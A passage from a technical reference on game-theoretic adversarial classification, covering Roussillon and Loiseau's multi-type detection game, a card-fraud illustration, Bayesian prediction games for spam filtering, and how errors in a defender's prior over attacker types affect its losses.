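The prior affects only how tight each cap should be, so it doesn't appear in this formula. Once the defender has set the caps, a rare attacker type can determine an input's detection probability just as a common one can.

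Roussillon and Loiseau's main theorem is that, for some set of caps, the defender can reach its equilibrium payoff using only threshold classifiers on π_G. The classifier with threshold t flags v if at least one type would still gain its cap or more from v when the defender catches it with probability t. If the payoffs are linear in the features, this amounts to using one linear classifier for each type and flagging an input when any of them flags it.

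In the earlier one-type model, the thresholds were on the attacker's reward, so a more rewarding attack was never less likely to be detected. This no longer holds when the loss from detection varies. In one of Roussillon and Loiseau's simulated games, inputs are numbered 0 to 100, and one attacker type gains r from input r if undetected but loses 30 times the last digit of r if detected. If we assume the attacker's expected gain is capped at 30, the defender has to flag input 70 with probability 40/70, about 0.57, because the attacker loses nothing if detected. The attacker would gain more from input 79 but lose 270 if detected, so a probability of 49/349, about 0.14, is enough (calculated for this reference).

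### How the prior sets the caps

A looser cap lets an attacker take more, and a tighter one produces more false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau's defender chooses the caps that maximise

−pₐ Σᵢ pᵢGᵢ − (1 − pₐ) Σᵥ C(v) P₀(v) π_G(v)

The left-hand sum is the expected loss to attackers if each type gains as much as its cap allows, and the right-hand sum is the expected loss from false alarms. The weights on the caps are the prior probabilities of the types. If a type is rare, letting it gain a little more hardly changes the expected loss, so its cap can be loose. If its probability is zero, the defender can set its cap at the most it could gain, and the type then has no effect on the classifier.

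Maximising this expression gives the best strategy out of all those available. If the defender uses π_G, no type gains more than its cap, so the defender's payoff is at least the value of the expression. Against any other strategy π, type i gains some amount Gᵢ. The strategy π_G for those gains flags each input as rarely as possible while holding every type to its Gᵢ, so π must flag every input at least as often. It therefore loses at least as much to false alarms, and can't guarantee the defender more than the expression's maximum.

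Under some combinations of caps, at least one attacker type must gain less than its cap. Suppose one fraudster cashes the full amount of a payment, another cashes half, and neither loses anything when detected. Capping the full-value fraudster at €50 holds the other to €25, so a cap of €40 on the half-value fraudster has no effect. The expression then understates the defender's payoff. Roussillon and Loiseau show that this never happens at the maximum, where each type gains exactly its cap.

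The expression is piecewise linear because π_G(v) is the largest of several linear functions of the caps. It is also concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and a linear program finds the exact answer in time polynomial in the number of inputs. When there are too many inputs, the defender can instead learn the caps from labelled samples or while the system is running.

The method relies on the game being strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The defender's loss from false alarms depends on the defender and the ordinary users but not on what the attacker does, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's behaviour. The two players' payoffs then become exact opposites, and the defender's equilibrium strategy is a minimax one. The defender therefore gains nothing by moving first. The provider in the earlier spam example did gain by committing openly,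 but only because altering messages reduced the spammer's payoff without raising the provider's.

### Why the defender has to randomise

Suppose a bank flags every payment above €70 and no others. Fraudsters will then take €70 each time. The bank would now do better to flag payments of €70 and stop flagging larger ones, since only ordinary customers still make those. But if it does, the fraudsters will move to the larger amounts. No fixed rule is stable, except in extreme cases, such as when false alarms do so little harm that the bank flags everything.

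Randomising also saves money for a bank that publishes its rule and sticks to it. With a fixed rule, the bank has to flag every payment above €70 to keep a fraudster from gaining more than €70. If a detected fraudster loses only the payment, the formula for π_G gives a detection probability of 1 − 70/A for a payment of A euros. The bank flags a €100 payment 30% of the time and a €700 payment 90% of the time, and the fraudster's expected gain is €70 in both cases. If a false alarm costs 0.6% of the payment, this rule saves an average of 42 cents on each valid payment above €70, compared with always flagging it (a calculation made for this reference).

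The saving depends on the fraudster not knowing the current draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which studies where a network operator should place its monitoring, explains that a mixed strategy could do no better than the best fixed configuration if the attacker saw the chosen configuration before acting. A bank should therefore draw a new threshold for every payment, because fraudsters could use a few test payments to find one that changed only once a month.

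*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) supports this in a different setting, where people alter an application, such as one for a loan, to get a favourable decision. The payoffs are not zero-sum, and all applicants share one cost function that the learner knows. The best randomised classifier can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed classifier is a randomised one that picks the same classifier every time. In one constructed example, the best fixed cut-off misclassified 61% of people and an even mixture of two cut-offs misclassified 50%, because those who wanted to cheat could get past only one of the two. Geary and Gouk also found that hiding a fixed classifier can work better than randomising while people act alone, but loses this advantage once they pool a few observations.

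In experiments on three real datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Randomising is less clearly worthwhile there than in the detection game, where the defender can adjust each input's detection probability separately.

### The card-fraud illustration

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the game with *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), a well-known dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 were fraudulent, which gives an attack rate pₐ of 0.00172. The average payment was €88.35 and the largest was €25,691.16. Most of the other features are anonymised combinations of the original ones, and the bank in the game uses only the amount.

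The model has a single attacker type and simple payoffs. An abstract fraudster who adapts to the bank's strategy replaces the recorded frauds. The fraudster gains the full amount A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank flags it. Flagging a valid payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount.

The bank flags a €700 payment with probability about 0.9 when ℓ is 0.006, but only about 0.1 when ℓ is 0.074. With one type and no loss from detection, π_G is 1 − G/A for payments above the cap, so these probabilities correspond to caps of roughly €70 and €630. The bank therefore lets each fraudster take about nine times as much when its false alarms are about twelve times as expensive.

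### Two kinds of fraudster

The illustration has only one attacker type, so it can't show the effect of the prior. The following extension, calculated for this reference, adds a second type. Full-value fraudsters, a share p₁ of attackers, cash the whole amount of an undetected payment. Half-value fraudsters, a share p₂ = 1 − p₁, cash only half, and the bank loses only that half, perhaps because it recovers the rest. Everything else is the same as in Roussillon and Loiseau's version.

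Suppose the bank caps the full-value fraudster's gain at g. The formula requires it to flag a payment of A with probability 1 − g/A if A is above g, and never if A is below g. A half-value fraudster then gains g/2 from any payment of g or more. Capping the half-value type's gain above g/2 would have no effect, and capping it below g/2 would require more flagging of every payment above g, so the bank has only one number to choose.

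Now let the bank raise g by €1:

- The full-value fraudster takes €1 more and the half-value fraudster 50 cents more, so the expected loss per payment rises by pₐ(p₁ + p₂/2).
- The probability of flagging a valid payment of A, for A above g, falls by 1/A. A false alarm on that payment costs ℓA, so the saving is ℓ whatever the amount. If S is the share of valid payments above g, the expected saving is (1 − pₐ)ℓS.

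The bank should raise g until the two are equal, which happens when

S = pₐ(p₁ + p₂/2) / [(1 − pₐ)ℓ]

With ℓ = 0.006 and only full-value fraudsters, the share of valid payments that the bank sometimes flags is S = 0.00172 / (0.99828 × 0.006), or about 29%. The table gives S for other values.

| Share of full-value fraudsters (p₁) | ℓ = 0.006 | ℓ = 0.074 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 21.5% | 1.7% |
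| 0 | 14.4% | 1.2% |

The top row is Roussillon and Loiseau's own game, so it can be compared with their published curve. Half of the payments in the data exceed €22 and a quarter exceed €77. The amount that 28.7% of payments exceed must lie between these two, probably closer to €77. The bank would then flag a €700 payment with a probability between 0.89 and 0.97, which agrees with the published figure of about 0.9. For ℓ = 0.074, the published curve implies that about 2.3% of valid payments exceed €630. That is plausible for such skewed data, but the quartiles are not enough to confirm it.

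When ℓ is below about 0.0017 and all fraudsters are full-value, the formula gives a share above 100%, which means that g is zero and the bank flags everything. Roussillon and Loiseau report the same outcome for ℓ = 0.001 in a simulated version of the fraud game.

The prior affects the strategy only through p₁ + p₂/2, the average fraction of a payment that a fraudster cashes. The two types' gains differ by a factor of two, so the prior can change S by at most a factor of two. Doubling ℓ has the same effect as going from all full-value fraudsters to none. If the second type cashed only a tenth of each payment, the prior could change S tenfold, and a wrong p₁ would cause a much larger error in g.

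The result in this example also depends on how much the bank loses. Suppose half-value fraudsters still cash half the amount, but the bank loses all of it because the other half goes to a middleman. Halving a fraudster's gain from every payment doesn't change which payment they prefer, so the two types behave identically and do the bank equal harm. The share is then 28.7% whatever the prior. More generally, if the bank loses kᵢ euros for every euro that type i gains, the weight on Gᵢ becomes pᵢkᵢ instead of pᵢ. A bank that knows how common each type is but misjudges how much damage each type does will therefore set the same caps as a bank with the wrong prior.

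### Attackers who want different inputs

Both fraudsters want the bank to overlook large payments, so a single g determines what each can gain. The simulated game instead has two types with opposed interests. Its inputs are numbered 0 to 100, and one type gains r from an undetected input r while the other gains 100 − r. Attackers send 20% of the inputs, a false alarm carries a penalty of 140, and ordinary users mostly send inputs near 20.

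When the defender faces only the type of attacker that prefers high numbers, it can concentrate on high numbers. Roussillon and Loiseau find that when a second type, which prefers low numbers, is equally likely, the first type can send more rewarding inputs than it could alone, because the defender has less reason to look for it. When the first type's share rises to 95%, it goes back to less rewarding inputs, and the second type, now at 5%, does better than when the two were equally likely. The second type also benefits because ordinary users often send low numbers, so flagging them would cause many false alarms.

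Being rare helps an attacker in this game, unless the attacker is the half-value fraudster. That fraudster gains g/2, and g is lowest when nearly everyone else is a full-value fraudster. The bank then flags large payments often because of the full-value type, and the half-value type has no other option. With two types, the only general rule is that raising p₁ can't increase G₁ − G₂ (derived for this reference). G₂ can still fall if G₁ falls by at least as much.

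### What the attackers would do

The equilibrium also predicts the attackers' behaviour. For every input that the defender flags only sometimes, the expected benefit of flagging attacks must equal the expected cost of false alarms, since otherwise the defender would flag it always or never. In the one-type fraud game, the fraudster therefore copies the distribution of valid payments above g, with 1/ℓ valid payments for each fraudulent one at every such amount. With ℓ = 0.006, the bank would flag about 167 valid payments for every fraud it caught, and with ℓ = 0.074 about 14 (calculated for this reference).

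The model predicts no fraud below g, because a fraudster who can expect €70 has no reason to take €10. But half the recorded frauds were for €9.25 or less, and the largest was €2,125.87. This doesn't refute the equilibrium, because the fraudsters of 2013 were not facing the bank in the model, but it does suggest that many of them wanted something other than the largest expected amount from a single payment. For example, they may have been testing whether a stolen card still worked. A bank using the model's strategy at ℓ = 0.006 would never flag such payments.

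Roussillon and Loiseau say that their payoffs are meant to illustrate the equilibrium in a simple case, not to be ready for use. The illustration has only one feature and one attacker type, so it doesn't test the anonymised features that real fraud detection relies on or the prior over types that distinguishes their game from its predecessor. Their simulations include several types, but with invented payoffs.

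### What the defender still has to know

The assumption that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss is more reasonable for card fraud than for most kinds of attack, since the bank usually has to refund the customer. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the gain may also be a fixed multiple of the loss. The assumption is harder to defend for detected attacks, because a fraudster who goes to prison loses a great deal and the bank doesn't gain a corresponding amount. The payoffs are then no longer opposites or fixed multiples of each other, so the proof that the best caps give an equilibrium strategy doesn't apply.

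The model also assumes that attackers are strategic. Roussillon and Loiseau regard this as an advantage, because an attacker who best-responds is predictable and the defender needs only one number per type. Against attackers who follow arbitrary fixed habits, the best classifier could be almost any function of the input. Roussillon and Loiseau can add such attackers to the game by subtracting the benefit of detecting them from the loss from false alarms, but only if the benefit never exceeds the loss. The model does not cover attackers whose habits change for reasons unrelated to any payoff.

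Most of what the defender must know is about the attacker types. It doesn't know which type it faces, but it has a complete list of them and knows exactly what each would gain or lose from every input. In the fraud example, the bank is unsure whether a fraudster cashes all or half of a payment, but it is certain that no fraudster cashes three quarters.

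## A continuous prior over how much the attacker values success

In the 2013 game by Großhans and colleagues, the attacker's type is a number, c, that can take any value in a range, rather than one of a list of types like the bank's. It measures how much the attacker cares about getting the prediction it wants, compared with avoiding changes to its data. The learner's prior p̂ over c might be a bell curve around a best guess. The game doesn't have to be zero-sum.

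### The two players' costs

The learner predicts a number from a list of features. In a spam filter, the features might be word frequencies, and the number might be a score that should be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The learner picks a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the score of a message with features x is the weighted sum x·w.

The attacker turns each message xᵢ into an altered message x̄ᵢ and has its own target score zᵢ, which for a spammer would be 0. In the quadratic version of the game, the learner minimises

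Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ·w − yᵢ)² + λ|w|²

and the attacker minimises

Σᵢ cᵢ(x̄ᵢ·w − zᵢ)² + Σᵢ |x̄ᵢ − xᵢ|²

Here yᵢ is the correct score and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty λ|w|² keeps the filter simple. The attacker's last term penalizes altering messages, and it grows with the square of the distance between the original and altered versions. An attacker with c = 0 leaves its messages unchanged, and one with a high c rewrites them heavily. The value of c can differ from message to message.

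Only the learner is uncertain, since the attacker knows both its own c and the learner's costs. According to Guo and colleagues, the 2013 paper treats this asymmetry as crucial.

A Bayesian equilibrium of this game consists of weights for the learner and a plan that gives the attacker's altered data for every possible value of c. As in Harsanyi's games, each is a best response to the other. The weights minimise the learner's cost averaged over p̂, and the plan minimises the attacker's cost for every c. Both players move at once, so each takes the other's strategy as given.

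### How far the attacker moves a score

With quadratic costs, the attacker's best response has a simple formula. Take one message, and let g = x·w − z be the gap between its present score and the attacker's target. Some changes to the message don't affect the score at all, and the attacker would pay for them without gaining anything. It therefore changes the message only in the direction of w, so that x̄ = x − tw for some number t. This lowers the score by t|w|² and costs t²|w|². The attacker picks t to minimise

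c(g − t|w|²)² + t²|w|²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = c(g − t|w|²), and therefore t = cg / (1 + c|w|²). The score moves by t|w|², which means that it closes a fraction

c|w|² / (1 + c|w|²)

of the gap. This agrees with the formula for the altered message that Guo and colleagues take from the 2013 paper.

If |w| = 1, an attacker with c = 1 moves the score halfway to its target, one with c = 4 moves it 80% of the way, and one with c = 9 moves it 90%. No attacker reaches its target, because closing the last bit of the gap takes more effort than it is worth.

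The learner's choice of weights also affects how much of the gap the attacker closes. At c = 4, the attacker closes 50% of the gap if |w| is 0.5 and 94% if |w| is 2. Large weights make a filter easier to manipulate because a small change in wording changes the score a lot.

### Why the mean of the prior is not enough

The learner can't simply replace its prior with a single best guess at c, even though that would make the game an ordinary one with known costs. The following numbers, calculated for this reference, show why. Suppose |w| = 1 and c is either 0 or 4 with equal chance. The attacker closes none of the gap when c = 0 and 80% of it when c = 4, for an average of 40%. An attacker with the mean value, c = 2, would close 67%.

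A learner that used only the mean would expect every spam message to lose two thirds of its score, but half of them lose nothing and half lose 80%, for an average loss of 40%. Using the mean always overestimates the average shift. The fraction rises more and more slowly as c grows, so very eager attackers raise the average less than indifferent ones lower it.

A different single value of c doesn't solve the problem either, because the right value depends on |w|. It is 2/3 when |w| = 1, which gives the correct average shift of 0.4, but 2/9 when |w| = 2. The learner is still choosing w, so it can't set c correctly in advance.

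Even the correct average shift would give the wrong average squared error, because squaring gives larger errors more weight. Suppose a spam message scores 1 before the attack and the attacker wants it to score 0. The learner's actual errors are 0 and 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.32. A uniform shift of 0.4 would give 0.16, and the shift at the mean of c would give 0.44.

### What the learner should do about it

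A filter with one feature and a single weight w shows how this affects the learner's choice (all calculations in this part and the next were made for this reference). The feature is the frequency of one telltale word, which is 1 in spam and 0 in legitimate mail. Legitimate messages always score 0, as they should, so errors come only from spam. A spammer with a given c reduces the word's frequency to 1/(1 + cw²), so its message scores w/(1 + cw²) instead of the correct score of 1. Again c is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and for now λ is 0.

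| How the learner chooses w | w | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits first, using the whole prior | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Ignores the attacker (c = 0) | 1.00 | 0.320 |
| Commits first, using only the mean (c = 2) | 0.71 | 0.335 |
| Plays the Bayesian equilibrium, moving at the same time | 1.13 | 0.341 |
| Commits first, guarding against the worst case (c = 4) | 0.50 | 0.406 |

The learner that uses only the mean does slightly worse than one that ignores the attacker. It lowers the weight to discourage a moderately eager spammer, but no such spammer exists, and the lower weight worsens its scores on the unaltered half of spam. The differences are small except for the worst-case strategy, which gives up a lot of accuracy on unaltered spam for a small gain on altered spam.

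The order of moves matters more here than whether the learner uses the whole prior or only its mean. When both move at once, the learner takes the diluted spam as given and raises the word's weight to compensate, which makes it worthwhile for the spammer to dilute the word further. A learner that commits first anticipates this reaction and keeps the weight lower.

*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) gives a method for solving the commit-first game when there is no formula for the attacker's best response. The method simulates an attacker improving its attack in small steps, then works out how the final attack would change if the learner adjusted its weights slightly. One version stores every step of the simulation, which takes more memory. The second keeps only the latest step but takes longer as the attacker's data gets larger. In a test problem,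 the second version's running time grew in proportion to the number of variables, while the first version's hardly changed.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua assume that the defender knows the attacker's utility, so c would have to be known. A learner with a prior over c could draw many values of c and simulate an attacker for each, though this would take more computation.

### When there is only one equilibrium

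The game in which both players move at once can have no equilibrium or more than one. Suppose c is known to be 2 in the one-word filter and λ is still 0. If the spammer expects a weight of w, it reduces the word's frequency to 1/(1 + 2w²). The learner's best response is then a weight of 1 + 2w², which is always larger than w, so the two sides escalate without end and there is no equilibrium. Under the earlier prior, half of spammers leave the word alone, which prevents this escalation because a very large weight would give their messages a score far above 1.

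A positive penalty on large weights also stops the escalation, but a small one can leave more than one equilibrium. With c = 0.2 and λ = 0.001, there are three equilibria, at weights of about 1.4, 3.7 and 14.9. Between the lowest and the highest, the learner's cost rises from about 0.002 to about 0.67, and the spammer's rises from 0.27 to 0.98. If the learner picks the lowest while the spammer prepares for the highest, almost all the spam gets a score near 0. Raising λ to 0.01 leaves a single equilibrium, at a weight of about 1.3.

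Großhans and colleagues gave conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium when costs are quadratic. Guo and colleagues extended the result to other costs. Their conditions are roughly as follows:

- Each player's cost is a smooth, convex function of that player's own action, so it has no separate low points in which a player could get stuck.
- The available actions form a closed and convex set, which means that any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed.
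- Each player's own costs resist a change of action more strongly than the other player's reaction encourages it.
- The players' actions are bounded.

The third condition, strict monotonicity, compares the players' marginal costs, meaning how fast each player's cost rises as its action changes, under any two different pairs of strategies. The change in each player's marginal cost is multiplied by the change in its action, and the sum of the two products, averaged over the prior, must be positive. If a stronger version holds, the actions don't have to be bounded.

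Because the average is over p̂, the prior can affect both where the equilibrium lies and whether it is unique. The conditions for uniqueness are sufficient but not necessary. In the one-word filter with c = 0.2, they would require limits on both players' actions and, if the weight and the word's frequency can both be zero, a λ of at least 0.25. However, the equilibrium is already unique at λ = 0.01.

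The extension to other loss functions is useful because squared error suits yes-or-no decisions poorly. It penalises a spam message with a score of 1.8 as much as one with a score of 0.2, although the first is plainly on the correct side. Guo and colleagues give logistic loss as an alternative. It is convex and smooth, and it penalises a message less the further its score is on the correct side. In their example, both the weights and the data are bounded.

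### Computing the strategy

Knowing that one equilibrium exists doesn't tell the learner how to find it. Guo and colleagues cite a result that even deciding whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. The method in the 2013 paper was a heuristic that wasn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues propose two algorithms that improve the learner's weights and the attacker's plan together, in small steps. One of them works for any prior, continuous or not, and converges to the equilibrium if the game is strictly monotone and a few technical conditions hold. In practice, it has to approximate the averages over the prior.

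The other algorithm handles a prior over a finite list of values of c. At each step, it draws one value from the prior and updates only the learner's weights and the plan for that value, so a step takes the same amount of computation however long the list is. Under the stronger monotonicity condition, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

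They also describe a simpler approach for quadratic attacker costs. It substitutes the formula for the attacker's best response into the learner's cost, draws values of c from the prior, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average cost. This problem isn't convex, so the method may find weights that are only locally best.

This solves the commit-first game, although Guo and colleagues present it as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium. The function that the learner minimises includes the attacker's response, so the learner anticipates that response instead of taking it as given. In the one-word filter, this is the difference between a weight of 0.90 and one of 1.13. A provider whose filter spammers can probe may well prefer the commit-first answer, but the theorems about a unique equilibrium don't apply to it.

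### The spam experiment

Großhans and colleagues compared their Bayesian strategy experimentally with the Nash strategy, minimax and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues used a similar set-up in 2021, with quadratic costs and *Spambase*, a public collection of 4,601 emails described mostly by the frequencies of certain words and characters. For each of ten random splits, they drew 500 emails for training and another 500 for testing. They tried Gaussian (bell-curve), gamma and lognormal priors over c. The last two allow only positive values and have a long tail of very eager attackers.

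They compared four learners:

- their own method, which samples c from the prior;
- the 2013 heuristic, which also uses the whole prior;
- a "Nash" learner, which treats c as known and equal to the prior's mean;
- ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights and takes no account of the attacker.

The measure was root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between a message's score and its correct label. The new method had the lowest error overall. The Nash learner and ridge regression had fairly low errors when the prior's variance was small, but did badly when it was large. The new method's advantage was clearest for Gaussian and lognormal priors with a larger mean or variance, and for gamma priors with a larger shape or scale, either of which raises both the mean and the variance.

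The shift formula helps explain why the Nash learner fails. The table below, calculated for this reference, uses |w| = 1 and lognormal priors on c. The mean of log c is fixed at 1, and only its standard deviation varies.

| Standard deviation of log c | Mean of c | Shift at the mean | True average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

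As the prior spreads out, a few attackers who value success extremely highly raise the mean of c, so the Nash learner prepares for a stronger attack even though the average attack gets weaker. In the last row, 84% of attackers have a c below the mean, which the learner treats as typical.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using the whole prior. The Nash learner used the 2013 heuristic with the prior replaced by its mean, so the new method differs from it both in using the whole prior and in how it solves the problem. Comparing the Nash learner with the 2013 heuristic on the whole prior would separate the two effects, but Guo and colleagues focus on the new method's lead over both. They also left out minimax, so their results don't show whether a learner with a prior does better than one that needs none. They didn't test the two algorithms with convergence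 guarantees either, because they thought it would be unfair to compare them with methods designed for quadratic costs.

The Gaussian prior is an odd choice for c, which measures how much the attacker values success. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, about 16% of draws are negative unless the distribution is truncated. A negative c describes an attacker that accepts a penalty for altering its messages to move them away from its own target.

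The test attackers also seem to have responded to a different filter from the one under test. Guo and colleagues computed one equilibrium on the training emails to get the filter and another on the test emails to get the attacks, so the attackers were responding to the equilibrium filter for the test emails. The errors of ridge regression and the Nash learner might change if spammers adapted to those filters directly.

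The most important limitation is that the test attackers came from the learner's own prior. For each test, Guo and colleagues drew 500 values of c from the distribution the learner had used in training, so p̂ equaled p in every run. The experiment therefore measures the value of a prior only when the prior is correct. Even when the variance was large, the learner using the whole prior knew its exact size, whereas a real email provider would have to estimate the spread of c as well as its mean.

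## What wrong probabilities over the right types cost

In practice, a defender's prior will be wrong to some degree. Suppose the defender has the right list of attacker types and knows how each would respond to any strategy, but assigns the types probabilities p̂ when the true probabilities are p. Its excess loss is the expected payoff it gives up by acting on p̂ instead of p.

### A bound on the excess loss

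Let the defender commit to a strategy x, and let uᵢ(x) be its payoff once an attacker of type i has seen x and best-responded. Let x* be the best strategy for the true distribution p, and x̂ the best one for the prior p̂. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The excess loss is then

Σᵢ pᵢ [uᵢ(x*) − uᵢ(x̂)]

= Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) [uᵢ(x*) − uᵢ(x̂)] + Σᵢ p̂ᵢ [uᵢ(x*) − uᵢ(x̂)]

≤ Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) [uᵢ(x*) − uᵢ(x̂)]

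≤ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

so it is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities.

The second line splits p into p̂ and the error, which requires uᵢ(x) to be the same under both distributions. It is the same because the list of types is correct and each attacker sees x before responding, so the defender's beliefs don't affect the response. The third line drops the sum weighted by p̂, which can't be positive because x̂ is the best strategy for p̂. The last line holds because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so any two differ by at most 1. If payoffs span a range R instead, the bound is R times as large.

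In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a bound twice as large for a leader who faces one or more followers of unknown type. They bound the errors in the payoffs of x* and x̂ separately, and bounding them together removes the factor of two. No smaller multiple of the sum would work for every game. Suppose one strategy gets 1 against the first type and 0 against the second, and another strategy does the reverse. If the first type's true probability is 0.6 and the defender believes it is just under 0.5, the defender picks the wrong strategy and loses 0.2, which is just under the sum of the absolute errors in the two probabilities.

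*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of step in an algorithm that leaves rare types out of its calculations. With K types and an accuracy level of ε, errors in the estimated probabilities change the estimated payoff by at most Kε, and the types left out add at most 3Kε. Leaving out a known type is the same as setting its p̂ to zero, so the bound above also covers that case.

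With many types, the bound is often useless. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common types and the defender sets p̂ to the frequencies it saw in 1,000 attacks. About 90% of the types never appeared, and the absolute errors add up to about 1.8, although the excess loss can't exceed 1. But a defender with two classifiers only needs to know which has the higher average payoff, and it can estimate the difference from 1,000 attacks with a standard error of at most about 0.03 (calculated for this reference). Personnat and colleagues prove more generally that the accuracy of the estimated payoffs depends mainly on how many actions the defender has, and hardly at all on the number of types.

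### A finite menu of classifiers

The bound also does not depend on which classifiers the defender can choose from. In the earlier example based on Dasgupta and colleagues' accuracies, the choice is between the plain classifier L₀ and the hardened L₂, because L₁ is never best at the costs assumed there. L₂ is better when more than about 28% of texts are strength-3 attacks. The following losses are this reference's own calculations.

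A defender who believes that 10% of texts are attacks uses L₀. If the truth is 60%, it gets

0.9392 − 0.2578 × 0.6 = 0.7845

where L₂ would have given it

0.9200 − 0.1898 × 0.6 = 0.8061

The error lowers the defender's payoff by 0.0216 per query, which over a million queries equals the value of 21,600 correct labels. In the reverse case, the defender believes the probability is 60% when it is actually 10%, so it uses L₂ and gets 0.9010. L₀ would have given it 0.9134, so this error lowers its payoff by 0.0124 per query.

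When the true share of attacks is 60%, a belief of 27% would have caused the same excess loss as a belief of 10%, because both lead to L₀. If the true share is 25%, a belief of 10% causes no excess loss. Once p̂ is on the wrong side of the switching point, the excess loss is 0.0680 times the distance between the true share and 28.2%, regardless of p̂. The largest errors in p̂ therefore do not always cause the largest excess losses. A defender who is unsure whether the share is 27% or 29% has little reason to seek a better estimate, since the wrong classifier would add less than 0.001 to its loss per query.

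Both losses are far below the bound, which is 1 here because each of the two probabilities is off by 0.5. The bound is loose because the classifiers are so similar that their payoffs against the same type of text never differ by more than 0.0488. The third line of the proof keeps those differences and gives 0.5 × 0.0680 = 0.034. This is still more than the defender lost by wrongly using L₀, because the proof dropped the 0.0124 that the defender believed it was gaining. Subtracting that gives the actual loss, 0.034 − 0.0124 = 0.0216.

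Something similar happens when the defender estimates what attackers want. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compares predictions of how much an attacker values each of two targets. Two equally accurate predictions can give the defender different payoffs, and some errors do not change the payoff. The paper argues for training the predictor on the defender's payoff, not on accuracy alone.

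### A continuous choice

A bank that limits fraudsters' gains can set the cap g at any amount, so even a tiny error in p̂ changes its strategy. But the excess loss from a tiny error is even smaller than the error.

The earlier fraud example, which extends Roussillon and Loiseau's card-fraud game, has full-value fraudsters, who cash a whole payment, and half-value fraudsters, who cash half. Let w be the average fraction cashed, so w is 1 if all fraudsters are full-value and ½ if all are half-value. Suppose valid payments follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which makes the calculation short (the calculation is again this reference's own). The share of valid payments above g is then e^(−g/m), and those payments exceed g by m on average. A false alarm on a payment of A costs ℓA and happens with probability 1 − g/A, so its expected cost is ℓ(A − g). The bank's expected loss per payment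 is

pₐwg + (1 − pₐ)ℓm e^(−g/m)

The first term is the loss to fraud and the second the loss from false alarms. The loss is lowest when

e^(−g/m) = pₐw / [(1 − pₐ)ℓ]

which is the earlier formula for the share of valid payments that the bank sometimes flags. At ℓ = 0.006, the share was 28.7% for w = 1 and 14.4% for w = ½.

Now suppose that every fraudster is full-value.

- If the bank knows this, it sets g = −m ln(0.287) = 1.248m. Fraud costs it 1.248pₐm and false alarms cost pₐm, for a total of 2.248pₐm.
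- If it takes every fraudster for half-value, it sets g = −m ln(0.144) = 1.941m. False alarms now cost only 0.5pₐm, but fraud costs 1.941pₐm, for a total of 2.441pₐm.

The expected loss is 8.6% higher, although the prior is as wrong as it could be. If m is €88.35, the average payment in the data, the cap rises from €110 to €171 and the expected loss from 34.2 to 37.1 cents per payment. The opposite error, mistaking half-value fraudsters for full-value ones, raises the expected loss by 10.4%. These percentages are only a rough guide to what a bank would lose, because the exponential assumption is crude and implies a median payment of €61 when the real median is €22.

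Smaller errors cost much less:

| Share of full-value fraudsters wrongly taken for half-value | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 8.6% |

For small errors, the excess loss is approximately pₐm(ŵ − w)²/2w, where ŵ is the bank's estimate of w, so doubling the error from 10% to 20% roughly quadruples the loss. The error is squared because the expected loss is flat at its lowest point. Moving g slightly away from the best value saves almost as much in false alarms as it adds in fraud, and the distance g moves is proportional to the error in the prior.

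This requires both a continuous choice and an expected loss that curves smoothly around its lowest point. In many Bayesian Stackelberg games the loss doesn't curve this way, even though the defender, as leader, can mix its actions in any proportions. Personnat and colleagues divide the leader's mixed strategies into regions within which no follower type changes its response. The leader's expected payoff is linear inside each region, so the best strategy lies at a corner of one of them. There are finitely many corners, and a wrong p̂ does not reduce the leader's payoff until it moves the leader from one corner to another. The boundaries depend on the followers' payoffs and not on p̂, so a leader with the wrong probabilities still predicts correctly how each type will respond.

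The expected loss in Roussillon and Loiseau's game also has corners when there are finitely many possible inputs, because it is then piecewise linear in the caps. With payments recorded to the cent, the corners are so close together that the bank's loss looks like a smooth curve.

### Different priors when both sides move at once

An attacker who can't see the defender's strategy predicts it from the prior they think the defender holds. If the two sides have different priors, each may therefore best-respond to a strategy the other isn't using.

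The spam example from the beginning illustrates this, with figures calculated for this reference. With the plain filter, the provider loses 1 if spam is unaltered and 6 if it is altered. With the hardened filter, it loses 3 if spam is unaltered and 4 if it is altered. Let q be the share of spammers whose cost of altering their messages is 2. The rest have a cost of 7, so they never do it. If both sides know that q is 0.4, the provider uses the plain filter, all the low-cost spammers alter their messages, and the provider's expected loss is 3. If both know that q is 0.8, the provider uses the hardened filter three quarters of the time, the low-cost spammers alter five eighths of their messages, and the expected loss is 3.5.

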